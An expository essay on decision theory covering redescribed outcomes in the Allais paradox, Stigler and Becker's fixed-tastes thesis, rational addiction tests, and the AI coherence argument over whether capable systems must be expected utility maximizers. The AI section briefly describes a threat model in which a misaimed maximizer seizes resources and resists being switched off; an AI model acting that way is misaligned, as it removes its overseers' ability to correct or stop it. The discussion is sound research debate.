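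Baccelli and Mongin call this rescue logically trivial, because the relabeled theory permits Allais's choices but doesn't imply them. The theory can still exclude the opposite pair of choices, Q1 and P2, but only with an added assumption about what people dislike, namely that regret always makes an outcome worse.

They also object that the relabeling is incomplete. Someone who takes P1 and draws ball 5 has missed out on 500 million and may regret that too. So they work through a rule that counts every regret. For each ball, a gamble's regret is the utility of the better prize minus the utility of the prize it pays, and the person chooses the gamble whose largest regret is smaller. Suppose the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million are 0, 10 and 15. The largest regret is 5 for P1 and 10 for Q1, so the person takes P1, as Allais recommended. But the largest regrets are also 5 for P2 and 10 for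 Q2, because the gambles in each pair differ only on balls 1 to 11. The person therefore takes P2, so the rule doesn't explain the paradox.

Disappointment works better because it depends on how a prize compares with what the same gamble could have paid on other balls. Suppose that utility equals money in millions, and that disappointment reduces utility by 50 whenever a prize is below the gamble's average. Q1 pays 139 on average and disappoints on 90 balls, so it is worth 139 − 45 = 94, which is less than the 100 from P1. Q2 pays 50 on average and also disappoints on 90 balls, so it is worth 5. P2 pays 11 on average and disappoints on 89 balls, so it is worth −33.5. This person therefore makes both of Allais's choices, P1 and Q2. Baccelli and Mongin say that judging each gamble by its worst result also yields both choices, but on their own figures this rule ranks P2 above Q2, because a zero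 from P2 is less disappointing than a zero from Q2.

If two gambles pay the same amount on some of the balls, then under expected utility theory the size of that amount shouldn't affect the choice between them. For a person who dreads disappointment, it does affect the choice, however she combines these disappointments, because it changes what she expects. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a worked-out theory of such feelings can preserve this principle or explain Allais's choices, but not both. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's version of regret theory can explain the choices, but it also violates the principle.

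In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) also doubt that the feelings would differ in the way the relabeling requires. They split each drawing into two stages without changing the overall odds. In the first stage, Q1 and Q2 both give the person an 11 percent chance of a ticket, which then pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Without the ticket, Q1 pays 100 million and Q2 pays nothing. Someone who gets the ticket and then wins nothing has missed the same 500 million in either case, and what he would have received without the ticket no longer matters. The argument works for people who disregard outcomes that are no longer possible, but real losers may not do so.

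Baccelli and Mongin therefore propose a stricter limit. They would accept a redescription only if it is part of a developed theory that explains the choices and isn't merely consistent with them. Few redescriptions meet this standard. The closest concerns Daniel Ellsberg's paradox, about bets on an urn whose mix of colors is partly unknown, and in that case the theorists also revised the theory they were defending. The standard still requires judgments about reasonableness. It starts from the view that the troublesome choices may be rational, and Baccelli and Mongin say that people eventually have to decide whether to defend the axioms or the choices.

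Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, would drop all substantial limits on how outcomes can be redescribed. Suppose a woman prefers x to y for no good reason and pays to get x. If x and y count as the same outcome under Broome's principle, she has failed to maximize expected utility. Schwarz thinks only her desire was irrational, because paying for x served that desire. He accepts that any behavior then fits the theory, and says a general theory of how to pursue one's goals should allow this.

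Schwarz thinks the dispute is largely verbal, because economists use "utility" for something narrower. They want to derive results such as the law of demand, so they assume that people care about material goods and not about how they got them. If he wanted to predict what people buy, he would keep the simple rule of maximizing expected utility and restrict the utility function instead, which would require him to say what shoppers care about. To predict next week's purchases from this week's, for instance, he would have to assume that a pear on Monday is as good to Ben as one on Thursday.

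## Stigler and Becker's proposal to hold tastes fixed

Assuming that a pear on Monday is as good to Ben as one on Thursday restricts what he cares about only a little. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed a much larger restriction. Their title is an old Latin saying that there is no arguing about tastes. Economists usually took it to mean that an explanation must stop at a difference in tastes. Stigler and Becker compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they "will be there next year, too, and are the same to all men." If people's behavior differs or changes, they thought, economists should keep looking for differences or changes in prices and incomes.

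The proposal combines two claims: that a person's tastes don't change over time (stability), and that tastes differ little from one person to another (uniformity). Either could be true without the other. For example, if Ben loves pears all his life and Carla always hates them, their tastes are stable but not uniform.

Revealed preference tests need to assume only that each person's tastes are stable. If tastes are also the same across people, an economist could pool the choices of different people. Suppose Ben had made only the first of his two contradictory purchases of apples and pears, and Carla, with the same $5, had made only the second. Each would have been consistent alone. But if they share one ranking of fruit and always want a little more, their purchases conflict just as Ben's did.

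Under this proposal, an economist can't say that Anna gave her hundred dollars away because she is kind and Carla burned hers because she likes fire. The economist might say instead that Anna is so rich that the money would have bought her little she didn't already have, or that Carla had an audience and could win a lot of admiration by burning the bill. Both explanations rely on circumstances that other people can check.

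Stigler and Becker call their thesis "an assertion about the world, not a proposition in logic," and admit that they can't prove it directly. Yet they want economists to choose between the two views of taste by asking which leads to more useful results, and that is how one chooses a rule. They end by calling the hypothesis both "trivial," because economists need only apply standard economic logic as widely as possible, and "a demanding challenge," because economists may not pass their hardest problems on to psychologists. As a rule, it removes one of the excuses of Boland's defender of maximization, who could otherwise say that a person's tastes had changed between two choices.

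### Producing music appreciation

Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist of the late nineteenth century, observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. This looks like a change in tastes, because the man listens more each year even though tickets are no cheaper.

Stigler and Becker's explanation uses a theory of household production that Becker had helped to develop. In this theory, people combine goods such as concert tickets with their own time and skills to produce what they ultimately want, such as music appreciation. The theory calls these products commodities, and the fixed utility function ranks amounts of them. Music appreciation isn't sold, so it has no market price, but it has a shadow price, which is what it costs the listener to produce a little more of it. If an hour of listening costs Anna $20 in tickets and lost earnings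 and gives her one unit of appreciation, the shadow price is $20. If practice then doubles the appreciation she gets from an hour, the shadow price falls to $10.

A simplified version of their model shows what happens to her hours. It ignores the value of today's practice for later listening. Let appreciation M be skill S times hours t:

M = S·t.

If an hour costs w, a unit of appreciation costs w/S. Suppose Anna's demand for appreciation has a constant elasticity e, which means that a 1 percent fall in its price raises the amount she wants by about e percent. With w fixed, M is then proportional to S^e. Dividing by S shows that her hours are proportional to

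S^(e − 1).

| Skill | Elasticity e | Cost of a unit of appreciation | Appreciation | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 2 | Halves | × 4 | × 2 |
| Doubles | 0.5 | Halves | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| Halves | 2 | Doubles | × 0.25 | × 0.5 |
| Halves | 0.5 | Doubles | × 0.71 | × 1.41 |

If Anna's elasticity is 2, doubling her skill doubles her hours. In the model, her taste is the same as before and the same appreciation of music now takes her less time, though her friends will say she has acquired a taste for music. If her elasticity is 0.5, she appreciates more music than before but spends less time on it, because each hour now gives her more appreciation.

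The last row models heroin use. Stigler and Becker suppose that users want euphoria and that each dose damages their capacity to feel it later. A user whose capacity has halved takes 41 percent more heroin if his elasticity is 0.5, but gets 29 percent less euphoria. His desire for euphoria hasn't changed, but he needs more heroin to produce it. Stigler and Becker conclude that heroin is addictive because demand for it is insensitive to price. This reverses the usual explanation, in which addiction makes demand insensitive to price.

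Stigler and Becker's full model also counts the effects of consumption on later years. An hour of music today makes later hours more productive, so the true cost of appreciation is w/S minus the value of the time saved later. That saving is larger for the young, who have more years of listening ahead of them, and part of the time they spend on music is an investment. With heroin, the future damage raises the true cost, and some people never start because they foresee that damage.

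In the simplified model, the elasticity e determines both how hours change with practice and how they respond to the cost of an hour, and economists can observe both. If the cost rises by 10 percent, hours fall by about 17 percent when e is 2 and by about 5 percent when e is 0.5. Someone whose listening grows with practice should therefore be sensitive to price. Stigler and Becker suggest using this link to tell whether an addiction is beneficial or harmful, by which they mean whether past use raises or lowers the capacity to benefit. If economists found that concertgoers listened more every year but hardly responded to price, the theory would imply that listening to music lowers the capacity to benefit from it. Few people would believe that, so such a finding could count against the theory.

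### Habits, advertising and fashion

People also seem to act from custom, without calculating. Stigler and Becker reply that calculating is expensive, and they work out when it pays to act from habit. Suppose Ben regularly buys the same item. Comparing shops costs him C each time and gets him the price p. After that, he goes back to the same shop, and each purchase costs a fraction δ more than the last because his information is getting out of date. If he makes r purchases between searches and we ignore compounding, his average cost per purchase is about

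C/r + p + δp(r − 1)/2.

Searching less often reduces the first term but raises the last. The total is lowest when C/r² = δp/2, which gives

r = √(2C/(δp)).

If a search costs $10, the best price is $5 and δ is 1 percent, Ben minimizes his average cost by searching once every 20 purchases. He then pays about $5.98 per purchase, compared with $15 if he searched every time and about $7.58 if he searched once every 100 purchases. An observer who saw him return to the same shop 19 times without looking elsewhere might conclude that he was acting out of habit or was one of Simon's satisficers.

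The rule also predicts when the habit will be weaker. If the item cost $20, Ben should search every ten purchases. An economist who only says "Ben is a man of habit" can't derive this. But working out the best interval takes effort too, and so does deciding how much effort to put into that. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs 2016) describes this as an infinite regress, which the economist John Conlisk noticed in arguments of this kind. Stigler and Becker's formula assumes that Ben has already decided to use it.

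Stigler and Becker treat age in a similar way. When a country develops, the young tend to give up old customs sooner than their parents do. Stigler and Becker argue that older people have spent decades acquiring skills suited to the old ways and have few years left to benefit from new ones. The old and the young could therefore respond differently even with identical tastes, so the difference need not mean, as people often conclude, that the young are more flexible or more easily seduced by novelty.

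Galbraith had argued that advertising creates new wants. Stigler and Becker answer that advertising changes what people believe, rightly or wrongly, about how much a product will do for them. If an advertisement convinces Carla that a necklace brings twice the prestige she had thought, the price of prestige halves for her, and she may buy more necklaces. In their model, firms can have more reason to advertise when their products compete closely with other sources of prestige, such as cars and furs. Fashion supplies social distinction, which is scarce because one person's gain is largely another's loss. When Carla's neighbors dress better, she loses distinction and has to spend more to recover it. Stigler and Becker therefore expect people in rich countries to follow fashion more closely than people in poor ones, even if their tastes are the same.

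### Where the freedom goes

Critics complained that economists could adjust their assumptions about tastes to fit any behavior. The household production model doesn't obviously solve this problem, because economists can adjust their assumptions about skills as well.

If nothing restricts a household's production functions, which describe how it turns goods into what it wants, then holding tastes fixed rules out no behavior. Suppose a traditional economist says that Anna's tastes changed, so that she maximized one utility function over market goods last year and a different one this year. A follower of Stigler and Becker can say that Anna has always wanted a single commodity, satisfaction, and always prefers more of it, but that her household turned goods into satisfaction according to the first function last year and the second this year. The two accounts imply exactly the same purchases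 at every price. The same method makes everybody's tastes alike. Ben and Carla can both want satisfaction and differ only in how they produce it, so their fruit purchases no longer conflict with the assumption that they share the same tastes.

Mises Daily makes a similar complaint. A person who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would ordinarily say that her tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker can say instead that her "consumption capital" changed, meaning the skills and experience she brings to eating ice cream, while her underlying tastes, which nobody ever observes, stayed constant. Jacobs likewise argues that anyone can fit stable preferences to any sequence of decisions after the fact, and gives Stigler and Becker's human capital as a prime example of an unobservable factor that makes this possible.

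Economists have also treated some traits as skills rather than tastes, even though most people would hesitate to call them skills. Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, models virtue as a form of human capital, "a tool rather than taste." An economist using such a model could say that Anna has no greater taste for giving than Ben but is better at producing whatever people get from it. If the gift is the only evidence of her skill, this explains no more than saying "she must have liked the flame."

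Stigler and Becker write that they have "partly translated" unstable tastes into variables in the household's production functions. They see this as an advantage because tastes come with "endless degrees of freedom," whereas prices and incomes are constrained by results such as the law that people buy less of something when its price rises. But this law limits economists only after they have specified the household's skills. It is also a weaker constraint than it seems, since Becker had shown in 1962 that people who choose at random obey it on average.

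The economist has less freedom in explaining behavior when the model specifies where skills come from. In the music model, they come from past listening and education, so two people with the same listening history, education, prices and income must listen for the same number of hours. If they don't, the economist can accept a counterexample or suppose that they differ in some other, unmeasured skill. Stigler and Becker's rule forbids explaining the difference by taste, but it allows explaining it by an unmeasured skill. An economist who wants the rule to be more than a change of vocabulary must also require evidence for any proposed skill beyond the behavior it is supposed to explain.

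### Rational addiction

Economists have tested the proposal most thoroughly on addiction. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Becker and Murphy developed the heroin example into a model that others could estimate from data. The utility a smoker gets at any moment depends on how much he smokes, c, on his other consumption and on a stock S that sums up his past smoking. In the simplest version, the stock changes at the rate

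c − δS,

so smoking adds to it and a fraction δ fades away in each period. The utility function itself never changes. This is a form of redescription, since a cigarette after ten years of smoking counts as a different option from a first cigarette.

Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads him to consume more later. This happens when past use raises the value of further use by more than it raises the future harm from that use. People who care less about the future give that harm less weight, so they are more prone to harmful addictions.

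When the effect of past use is strong enough, the model has a threshold in the stock of accumulated past use. Suppose a tenth of the stock fades each year and the threshold is 100. A smoker exactly at the threshold smokes ten units a year, which replaces what fades. If his stock is slightly higher, he smokes more than enough to replace the loss, so his stock and his smoking both grow. If it is slightly lower, both shrink until he stops. This would explain why many people smoke a lot or not at all and few smoke a little. It would also explain how a temporary strain, such as fighting in Vietnam, can cause a lasting addiction if it pushes someone past the threshold.

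In this simple form, though, every teenager who has never smoked starts with a stock of zero. Becker and Murphy found that unattractive, so they let events such as divorce, unemployment and peer pressure add to the stock directly. This again lets researchers explain behavior by assuming a cause they haven't observed. They can test whether divorce leads to drinking if they have records of people's divorces, but not if they infer the stress from the drinking itself.

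The model also lets tastes differ between people. In 1977, Stigler and Becker wrote that a consistent believer in stable preferences would assume that people don't discount the future at all, and that they knew of no significant behavior that time preference had helped explain. In 1988, Becker and Murphy used differences in time preference to explain who becomes an addict. They also suggested another interpretation, in which old people seem impatient without having different tastes, because they have fewer years left in which to suffer later harm. But Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more shortsightedly than older and more educated ones. The age difference is the opposite of what this interpretation implies, though Becker and Murphy warned that old and young people also differ in other ways,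 such as health.

The two models also make different predictions about prices. Stigler and Becker expected taxes on cigarettes, or prison for heroin dealers, to have a relatively small effect on how much addicts use. In Becker and Murphy's model, a lasting price rise tends to reduce long-run consumption more for more addictive goods, because smoking less this year makes people want to smoke less next year. Becker and Murphy cite estimates that a 10 percent rise in cigarette prices eventually cuts smoking by about 6 percent, which they don't consider small. Because both models hold tastes fixed, evidence on prices can count against one of them without counting against that shared assumption. Popper made the same point about models that share the rationality principle.

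### Milk, eggs and cigarettes

Becker and Murphy anticipated the objection that they had only renamed changing tastes, and answered that "more than language is involved." In their model, a smoker who learns that cigarettes will cost more next year cuts down now, because he expects to smoke less next year and a large stock would then be less use to him. A smoker who acts only on past habit has no reason to cut down until the price rises. Becker and Murphy regarded this difference as a major way to tell rational addiction from shortsighted habit.

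They also offered evidence that smokers look ahead. The US Surgeon General published the first official report on smoking and health in 1964. They cite estimates that the report had lowered cigarette consumption per person by 34 percent after eleven years. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third, although the diseases it causes were decades away for them. This is good evidence against the view that smokers ignore the future, but weaker evidence that tastes stayed the same, because smoking may also have become less respectable in those years.

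The test that became standard comes from a 1994 paper by Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy. As Dragone and Raggi (2021) explain in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, its simplest form relates consumption this year to the price and to consumption in the years before and after:

c_t = a + b·c_(t−1) + d·p_t + f·c_(t+1).

If b is positive, past use encourages present use. If f is positive, researchers take this as a sign that people look ahead, because someone who plans to smoke more next year has less reason to hold back now.

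*An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) applied the test to goods that nobody considers addictive. Milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive, and according to Dragone and Raggi, milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

Consumption often changes slowly, which can produce false signs of addiction. Suppose each year's milk consumption is 0.9 times the previous year's plus a random amount, and nobody looks ahead. The best estimate of one year's consumption from the years just before and after it still gives each a weight of 0.9/(1 + 0.9²), or about 0.5. Next year's consumption therefore seems to influence this year's, although consumption in one year affects only later years. Researchers usually try to avoid this by using prices to predict consumption in the neighboring years. Auld and Grootendorst simulated data and found that false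 signs of addiction were still likely when consumption was highly correlated from year to year, or when even a small part of the variation in prices was related to demand.

Dragone and Raggi argue that the equation is at fault because it has many solutions that explode over time and only one that describes a rational addict. They derived a different equation for that solution, replacing next year's consumption with next year's price, and estimated it on the same annual Canadian data.

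| Good | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of this year's price | Effect of next year's price | Standard error for next year's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 | −0.093 | −0.140 | 0.015 |
| Milk | 0.772 | −0.478 | 0.285 | 0.169 |
| Eggs | 0.832 | −0.087 | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| Oranges | 0.751 | −0.634 | 0.136 | 0.120 |

Dragone and Raggi could distinguish the effect of next year's price from zero only for cigarettes, so they conclude that only cigarettes are rationally addictive. The result for milk is less clear than the result for cigarettes, because the milk estimate is twice as large and is indistinguishable from zero only because it is imprecise. Dragone and Raggi count an effect in either direction as a sign of looking ahead, so a more precise estimate of the same size would have led them to classify milk as addictive again.

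Gruber and Köszegi's *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001) showed that the earlier support for the theory was "very fragile" and provided better evidence. They looked at cigarette tax increases that American states had enacted but not yet put into effect, and found strong evidence that smoking falls once an increase has been announced. This is close to what Becker and Murphy had predicted.

Evidence that smokers respond to announced taxes refutes the claim that they never look ahead, but it doesn't show that their tastes are fixed. Gruber and Köszegi also worked out a version of rational addiction theory in which smokers make plans and fail to keep them, because they always give extra weight to the present. Dragone and Raggi note that nobody can derive a sharp test to distinguish that version from the original, since both predict a response to announced taxes. A smoker who expected his own tastes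 to change could also cut down in advance.

Stigler and Becker still deserve some credit for the finding, because their rule led to the model that prompted it. An economist satisfied with saying that smokers acquire a taste for smoking would have had little reason to check what they do between the announcement of a tax and the day it takes effect. Popper's followers defend the rationality principle in the same way, as a guide to what to investigate.

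### Whether tastes have to be fixed

In the title of his 1989 critique of Stigler and Becker, Tyler Cowen asks whether all tastes are "constant and identical." The claim that tastes are identical across people is harder to defend than the claim that they are constant over time. An economist who compares a person with her earlier self can assume that much about her has stayed the same, including many things nobody has measured. Two strangers may differ in all of these things, so an economist who assumes they have the same tastes has to attribute many more differences to skills and circumstances.

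A field experiment by Dasgupta, Gangadharan, Maitra and Mani (2014), *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: An Experimental Investigation*, supports the same conclusion. They randomly chose whose opportunities to change, and measured attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence over time. The changes in risk-taking and competitiveness were consistent with stable preferences that respond to circumstances in a fixed way, as Stigler and Becker would expect, but confidence seemed to depend on past experience. People also differed considerably at any one time.

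The experiment therefore gives some support to stability and little to uniformity. The result for confidence is only weak evidence against either, because confidence is at least partly a belief about one's own abilities, and beliefs should change with experience. The support for stability is also limited. Jacobs points out that researchers can't observe preferences directly, so they can only test stability together with rationality, and even choices that look consistent may be so by coincidence.

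Michael and Becker gave the main argument for banning explanations based on changes in taste in 1973. They said that nobody had a good theory of how tastes form, so a model that allowed tastes to change could explain any observation and would provide no insight. This is a good reason not to invoke a change of taste whenever a prediction fails, but not to rule out such changes forever, because somebody may come up with a theory of them. Jacobs surveys models of habit, status, emotion and social influence, and thinks Michael and Becker's claim is no longer defensible.

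Philosophers have since worked out what theories of changing tastes could look like. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley 2008) compares three of them. In the first, people's preferences change only because they receive new information. Anna might stop wanting to go to a concert because she learns that the pianist is ill. In the second, her prior beliefs can change too, so she might come to trust critics less in general. In the third, her fundamental desires can also change, and she might begin to care about music itself. Becker's thesis does not allow this last kind of change, and according to Dietrich and List (2011), standard models of rational choice don't either. They built a model in which preferences change for reasons other than information. Such a model can allow tastes to change while still limiting how they change.

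Emmett (2006), in *De gustibus est disputandum*, answered Stigler and Becker in the style of Frank Knight, an older Chicago economist. The title drops the "non" from theirs, so it means that tastes are something to argue about. Knight had argued in the 1920s that people want to have better wants, as well as to satisfy the ones they have. A man may go to concerts he doesn't enjoy because he thinks he ought to care about music and hopes that he will. Stigler and Becker can describe him as investing in a skill, but not as thinking that his present tastes are poor and trying to replace them, although he may well describe himself that way.

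The assumption of fixed tastes matters most when economists use the theory to judge what is good for people. Stigler and Becker write that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences would be worse off if somebody prevented him from using it. Gruber and Köszegi point out that, on this view, governments should regulate addictive goods only because of the harm that addicts do to others. But if heroin changes what a person wants, someone has to decide whether to judge his life by the wants he had before or the ones he has now. That question doesn't arise if tastes are fixed, but an economist who assumes fixed tastes because the assumption is useful for finding explanations hasn't shown that the question has no answer, or that the addict's original wants don't count.

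Stigler and Becker can best reply by defending the rule only as a way to find explanations. They asked economists to judge it by its results, some of which are good, such as the formula for when habits break and the search for responses to taxes that haven't started yet. By that standard, an economist can keep the rule when studying one person over a few years and drop it when comparing strangers, if it no longer leads to explanations there that others can check. Stigler and Becker were less strict than their ban suggests. Near the end of the paper, they say they would welcome an explanation of "why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart," even if it came from another science.

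## The claim that capable AI systems must be maximizers

Stigler and Becker defended the assumption of fixed tastes by pointing to what it helps economists find. Some researchers who study the dangers of AI make the bolder claim that any sufficiently capable AI system will act as an expected utility maximizer, because a system that didn't would keep losing things it values. Researchers call this reasoning the coherence argument. They call a system coherent if its choices satisfy the requirements of expected utility theory. The argument's best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

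AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the simplest example. Suppose a system prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. If it starts with an apple, a trader can swap the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear and the pear for an apple. The system then has an apple again but three cents less, and the trader can start over.

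The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, quotes Yudkowsky's summary of the argument. Its premise is that violations of coherence correspond to "qualitatively destructive or dominated behaviors." A course of action is dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Yudkowsky argues that strong and general optimization should remove such behaviors wherever a better alternative takes little computation to find. He concludes that people should not expect to predict any particular violation in a strongly optimized system, because optimization would already have removed any violation they could foresee.

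This conclusion matters because many researchers expect maximizers to be dangerous. Resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a powerful system with a slightly wrong goal might take what people need and resist attempts to switch it off. Yudkowsky gave a 75 percent probability that any AI system powerful enough to affect humanity's survival would have undergone strong, general optimization. As an exception, he imagined a system that gets its power from running fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware and that people somehow prevent from modifying itself.

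### A robot that only twitches

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, answered that every possible system maximizes expected utility, so Yudkowsky's conclusion excludes nothing. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, begins with a system's policy, the rule that determines its action after every possible history. A history lists everything the system has observed and done so far. For each history h and action a, he defines

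U(h, a) = 1 if the policy chooses a after h, and 0 otherwise.

One of his examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it can twitch left, twitch right or stay still at each of three steps, and its motors follow a fixed random list: left, right, right. U gives one point for each step that matches the list. Of the 27 possible runs, only the one the robot follows scores 3, and the rest score less, so the robot maximizes U.

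The formula needs a small change when a run can end early. If the third twitch would break the robot, it would lose one point by staying still but might collect ten more later. A commenter suggested giving the robot no points from the first time it departs from its actual behavior, and Shah, who had been assuming that runs never end, agreed. A simpler version gives 1 to every complete history in which the system behaves as it actually does, and 0 to the rest.

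This method, which fitted a utility function to Carla's burned bill, takes redescription to its limit because a history includes every detail that could distinguish two options. The system that trades fruit in a circle may prefer histories with circular trades. Ngo discusses a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return. Yudkowsky regards such a traveler as incoherent, but the traveler may like round trips. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the same point with an airline that boasts of having pumped money out of a passenger who flew to Paris and home.

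Shah grants that a robot trying to twitch as often as possible could be dangerous, because it would have reason to gather resources and avoid breaking down. A robot whose motors are connected to a random list has no such reason. If it breaks, its behavior still maximizes some other utility function, one that assigns 1 to its breaking at that moment. In principle, the robot could contain an accurate model of the world that has no effect on its motors, so Shah thinks it could be intelligent without having goals.

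He therefore attributes the danger to goal-directed behavior, meaning behavior that intuitively seems aimed at achieving something. He agrees that nobody would build an intelligent robot that only twitches, but that is a fact about the people who build robots and doesn't follow from the mathematics of expected utility.

### What the claim forbids

Whether any behavior could contradict the claim depends on what the utility function covers and what an observer sees. A history-based utility function covers whole courses of events, including the system's own acts, while an outcome-based one covers only results, regardless of how the system brought them about. The observer may see a single run or the system's choices from many menus with overlapping options.

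| | One observed run | Choices from many menus |
|---|---|---|
| History-based utility | Forbids nothing, because the actual run can get 1 and all others 0 | Forbids nothing, because each choice belongs to a different history |
| Outcome-based utility | Forbids nothing, because the actual result can get 1 and all others 0 | Forbids cycles, but only if the observer can exclude indifference |

The fruit example fits each of the four cases. In a single run, the observer sees the system end up with an apple and three cents less. The run is a success under a utility function that ranks this result above all others. To call it a failure, the observer must first assume that having money is part of the system's goal.

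If utility is defined over histories, observing a system's choices from more menus can't rule out that it maximizes utility. An apple the system chose over a pear and an apple it gave up for a quince are different options because they belong to different histories. No two choices can conflict because the same option never comes up twice.

Now suppose utility covers only the fruit and researchers start three identical copies of the system. One copy takes an apple over a pear, another takes a pear over a quince, and the third takes a quince over an apple. No ranking without ties fits all three choices. As with Ben's purchases, though, this counts against the claim only if researchers can exclude indifference. For AI systems, a mathematical reason to set ties aside is that two utilities drawn at random from a continuous range will almost never be equal.

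Restarting copies of a program also avoids a problem that Dasgupta and colleagues raised about people, whose choices may change after they have just eaten an apple. Researchers still have to decide which results count as the same. Ngo points out that the traveler who returns to San Francisco is older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the trip. People ignore most such differences, but no theorem rules out a system with strong preferences about the exact timing of rustling leaves. Researchers must also know what the system believes, because a copy that gives up an apple may believe the apple is rotten.

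Shah later conceded that the claim isn't vacuous for someone who knows a system's counterfactual behavior, meaning what it would do in situations that don't arise. Knowing this isn't always enough, though, because his own formula already covers a complete policy, including the system's response to every history that never happens. Counterfactual behavior can contradict the claim only if the same options appear on more than one menu, which is possible when the options are results but not when they are histories that include the system's own choices. Shah didn't think the concession affected his main point. He was criticizing people who infer danger from intelligence alone, and someone who knows only that a system is intelligent doesn't know what it would choose from many menus.

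Defenders of the argument also cannot simply define utility over the state of the world at a single moment, because many ordinary goals concern how events unfold. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. Nobody could tell from the state of the world in any one year whether she had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers might be lost or forged. If the definition excluded such goals, many sensible people would count as incoherent.

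### Applying Boland's classification

If any history-based utility function counts, the claim that capable AI systems must be maximizers can't be false. Shah's formula gives a function for every policy, so it is a theorem that every capable system maximizes some utility function, as do incapable systems, thermostats and rocks. Boland could reject the charge of tautology in economics because he could conceive of a person who maximizes nothing. The charge succeeds here because nobody can conceive of a policy that Shah's formula doesn't fit. The claim also implies nothing about danger, since it is true of all behavior and most behavior is harmless.

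The claim might instead be that every sufficiently capable system maximizes some unspecified function of results. This isn't a tautology, because we can imagine a capable system that chooses in circles, picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. Its all-and-some form (for every such system, there is some function it maximizes) doesn't make it metaphysical either, because Mongin's reply to Boland applies to machines too, and a strict cycle would refute the claim.

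Defenders of the claim could still protect it from every test by redescribing the results or attributing strange beliefs to the system, as economists have done with people. Because the claim covers only "sufficiently" capable systems, they can also dismiss any system that makes circular choices as insufficiently capable, an excuse economists don't have. This is reasonable if they measure capability separately and commit to a threshold in advance, but otherwise it immunizes the claim against evidence. Yudkowsky's summary is easier to test in one respect, because it concerns what people can predict. If a researcher forecasts a violation in a system that Yudkowsky has already accepted as strongly optimized, and the violation occurs, he was wrong.

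A claim that names the goal is much easier to refute. A single game in which a chess program finds checkmate in one move and then resigns would refute the claim that it maximizes its chance of winning. But the coherence argument doesn't identify any system's goal, so evidence about the goal has to come from somewhere else, such as how people designed or trained the system.

One proposal from the debate narrows the possible goals without naming one. It treats two histories as the same unless some optimizing process in our world would favor one over the other. No such process is likely to favor one random order of a robot's twitches over another, so no permitted utility function does either. The author's thousand-year goal is still allowed, because people do care about such things. Like Broome's rule for separating outcomes, the proposal requires someone to judge which differences matter. Ngo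 replied that arguments for the claim would then rest on empirical facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence arguments add little to those facts.

### What the theorems leave out

The coherence argument also needs a theorem that connects losses with maximization. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there isn't one. In the most commonly cited result, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over gambles fit an expected utility function exactly when they are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy independence, the axiom that Allais's choices violate. The proof doesn't involve traders or losses. Another result, the complete class theorem, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

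Thornley mainly challenges the assumption of completeness. Suppose a system has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If it were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

A trader may try to exploit the gap. The system starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, losing the dollar. Thornley proposes a rule against choosing any option worse than one the system has already turned down. Under this rule, the system keeps the album and loses nothing. He argues that the rule defeats every scheme of this kind and never makes the system act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are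 coming, and it can reason backward from them.

Such a system would still fail the test with many menus. One fresh copy may take the album over the egg with the dollar, another may take the egg alone over the album, and a third will take the egg with the dollar over the egg alone. No ranking fits all three choices if the system strictly prefers having the extra dollar. Researchers could therefore show that the system maximizes no function of results, even though no trader could exploit it. Avoiding losses requires less than maximizing, but the coherence argument depends on their being equivalent.

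Shah replied that every theorem has conditions, and he proved a small theorem about money pumps. It concerns a system that has a price for moving from any situation to any other. If the system would pay to trade an apple for a quince and the quince for a pear, it must demand payment to trade the pear back for the apple, or someone could profit by taking it through all three trades. Thornley answered that this only rules out cycles, and that expected utility theory requires far more. Shah had already acknowledged that his theorem assumes completeness, because the system has a price for every move.

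They eventually agreed that no theorem derives expected utility maximization from avoiding losses alone, but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had only left out a condition. Shah also thought he had already raised Thornley's doubt about completeness in 2018, when he wrote that coherence arguments don't show that a system must have preferences.

### Preferences inside the system

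Grace accepts that coherence is compatible with any behavior but thinks it can still make some behavior more likely. This reply alone can't defend the history-based version of the claim. If a statement is true of all systems whatever they do, learning that it is true of one system gives us no reason to change what we expect from it. Grace therefore needs her other point, that a system whose behavior fits some utility function may still have conflicting preferences internally.

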